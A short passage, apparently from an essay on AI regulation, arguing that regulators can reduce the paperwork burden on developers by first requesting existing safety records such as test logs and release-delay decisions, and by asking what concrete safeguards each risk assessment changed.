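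Nobody appears to have measured how much time developers move from safety research to writing filings, so the net effect is unknown. A regulator can avoid adding to that time by first asking for records that safety work already produces, such as test logs, alerts and decisions to delay a release, before it asks for new prose. It can also ask what each assessment changed. If a developer has written four quarterly risk summaries and can't name a safeguard it tightened, a test it added or a plan it dropped because of them, the regulator has good reason to look at the work behind them.
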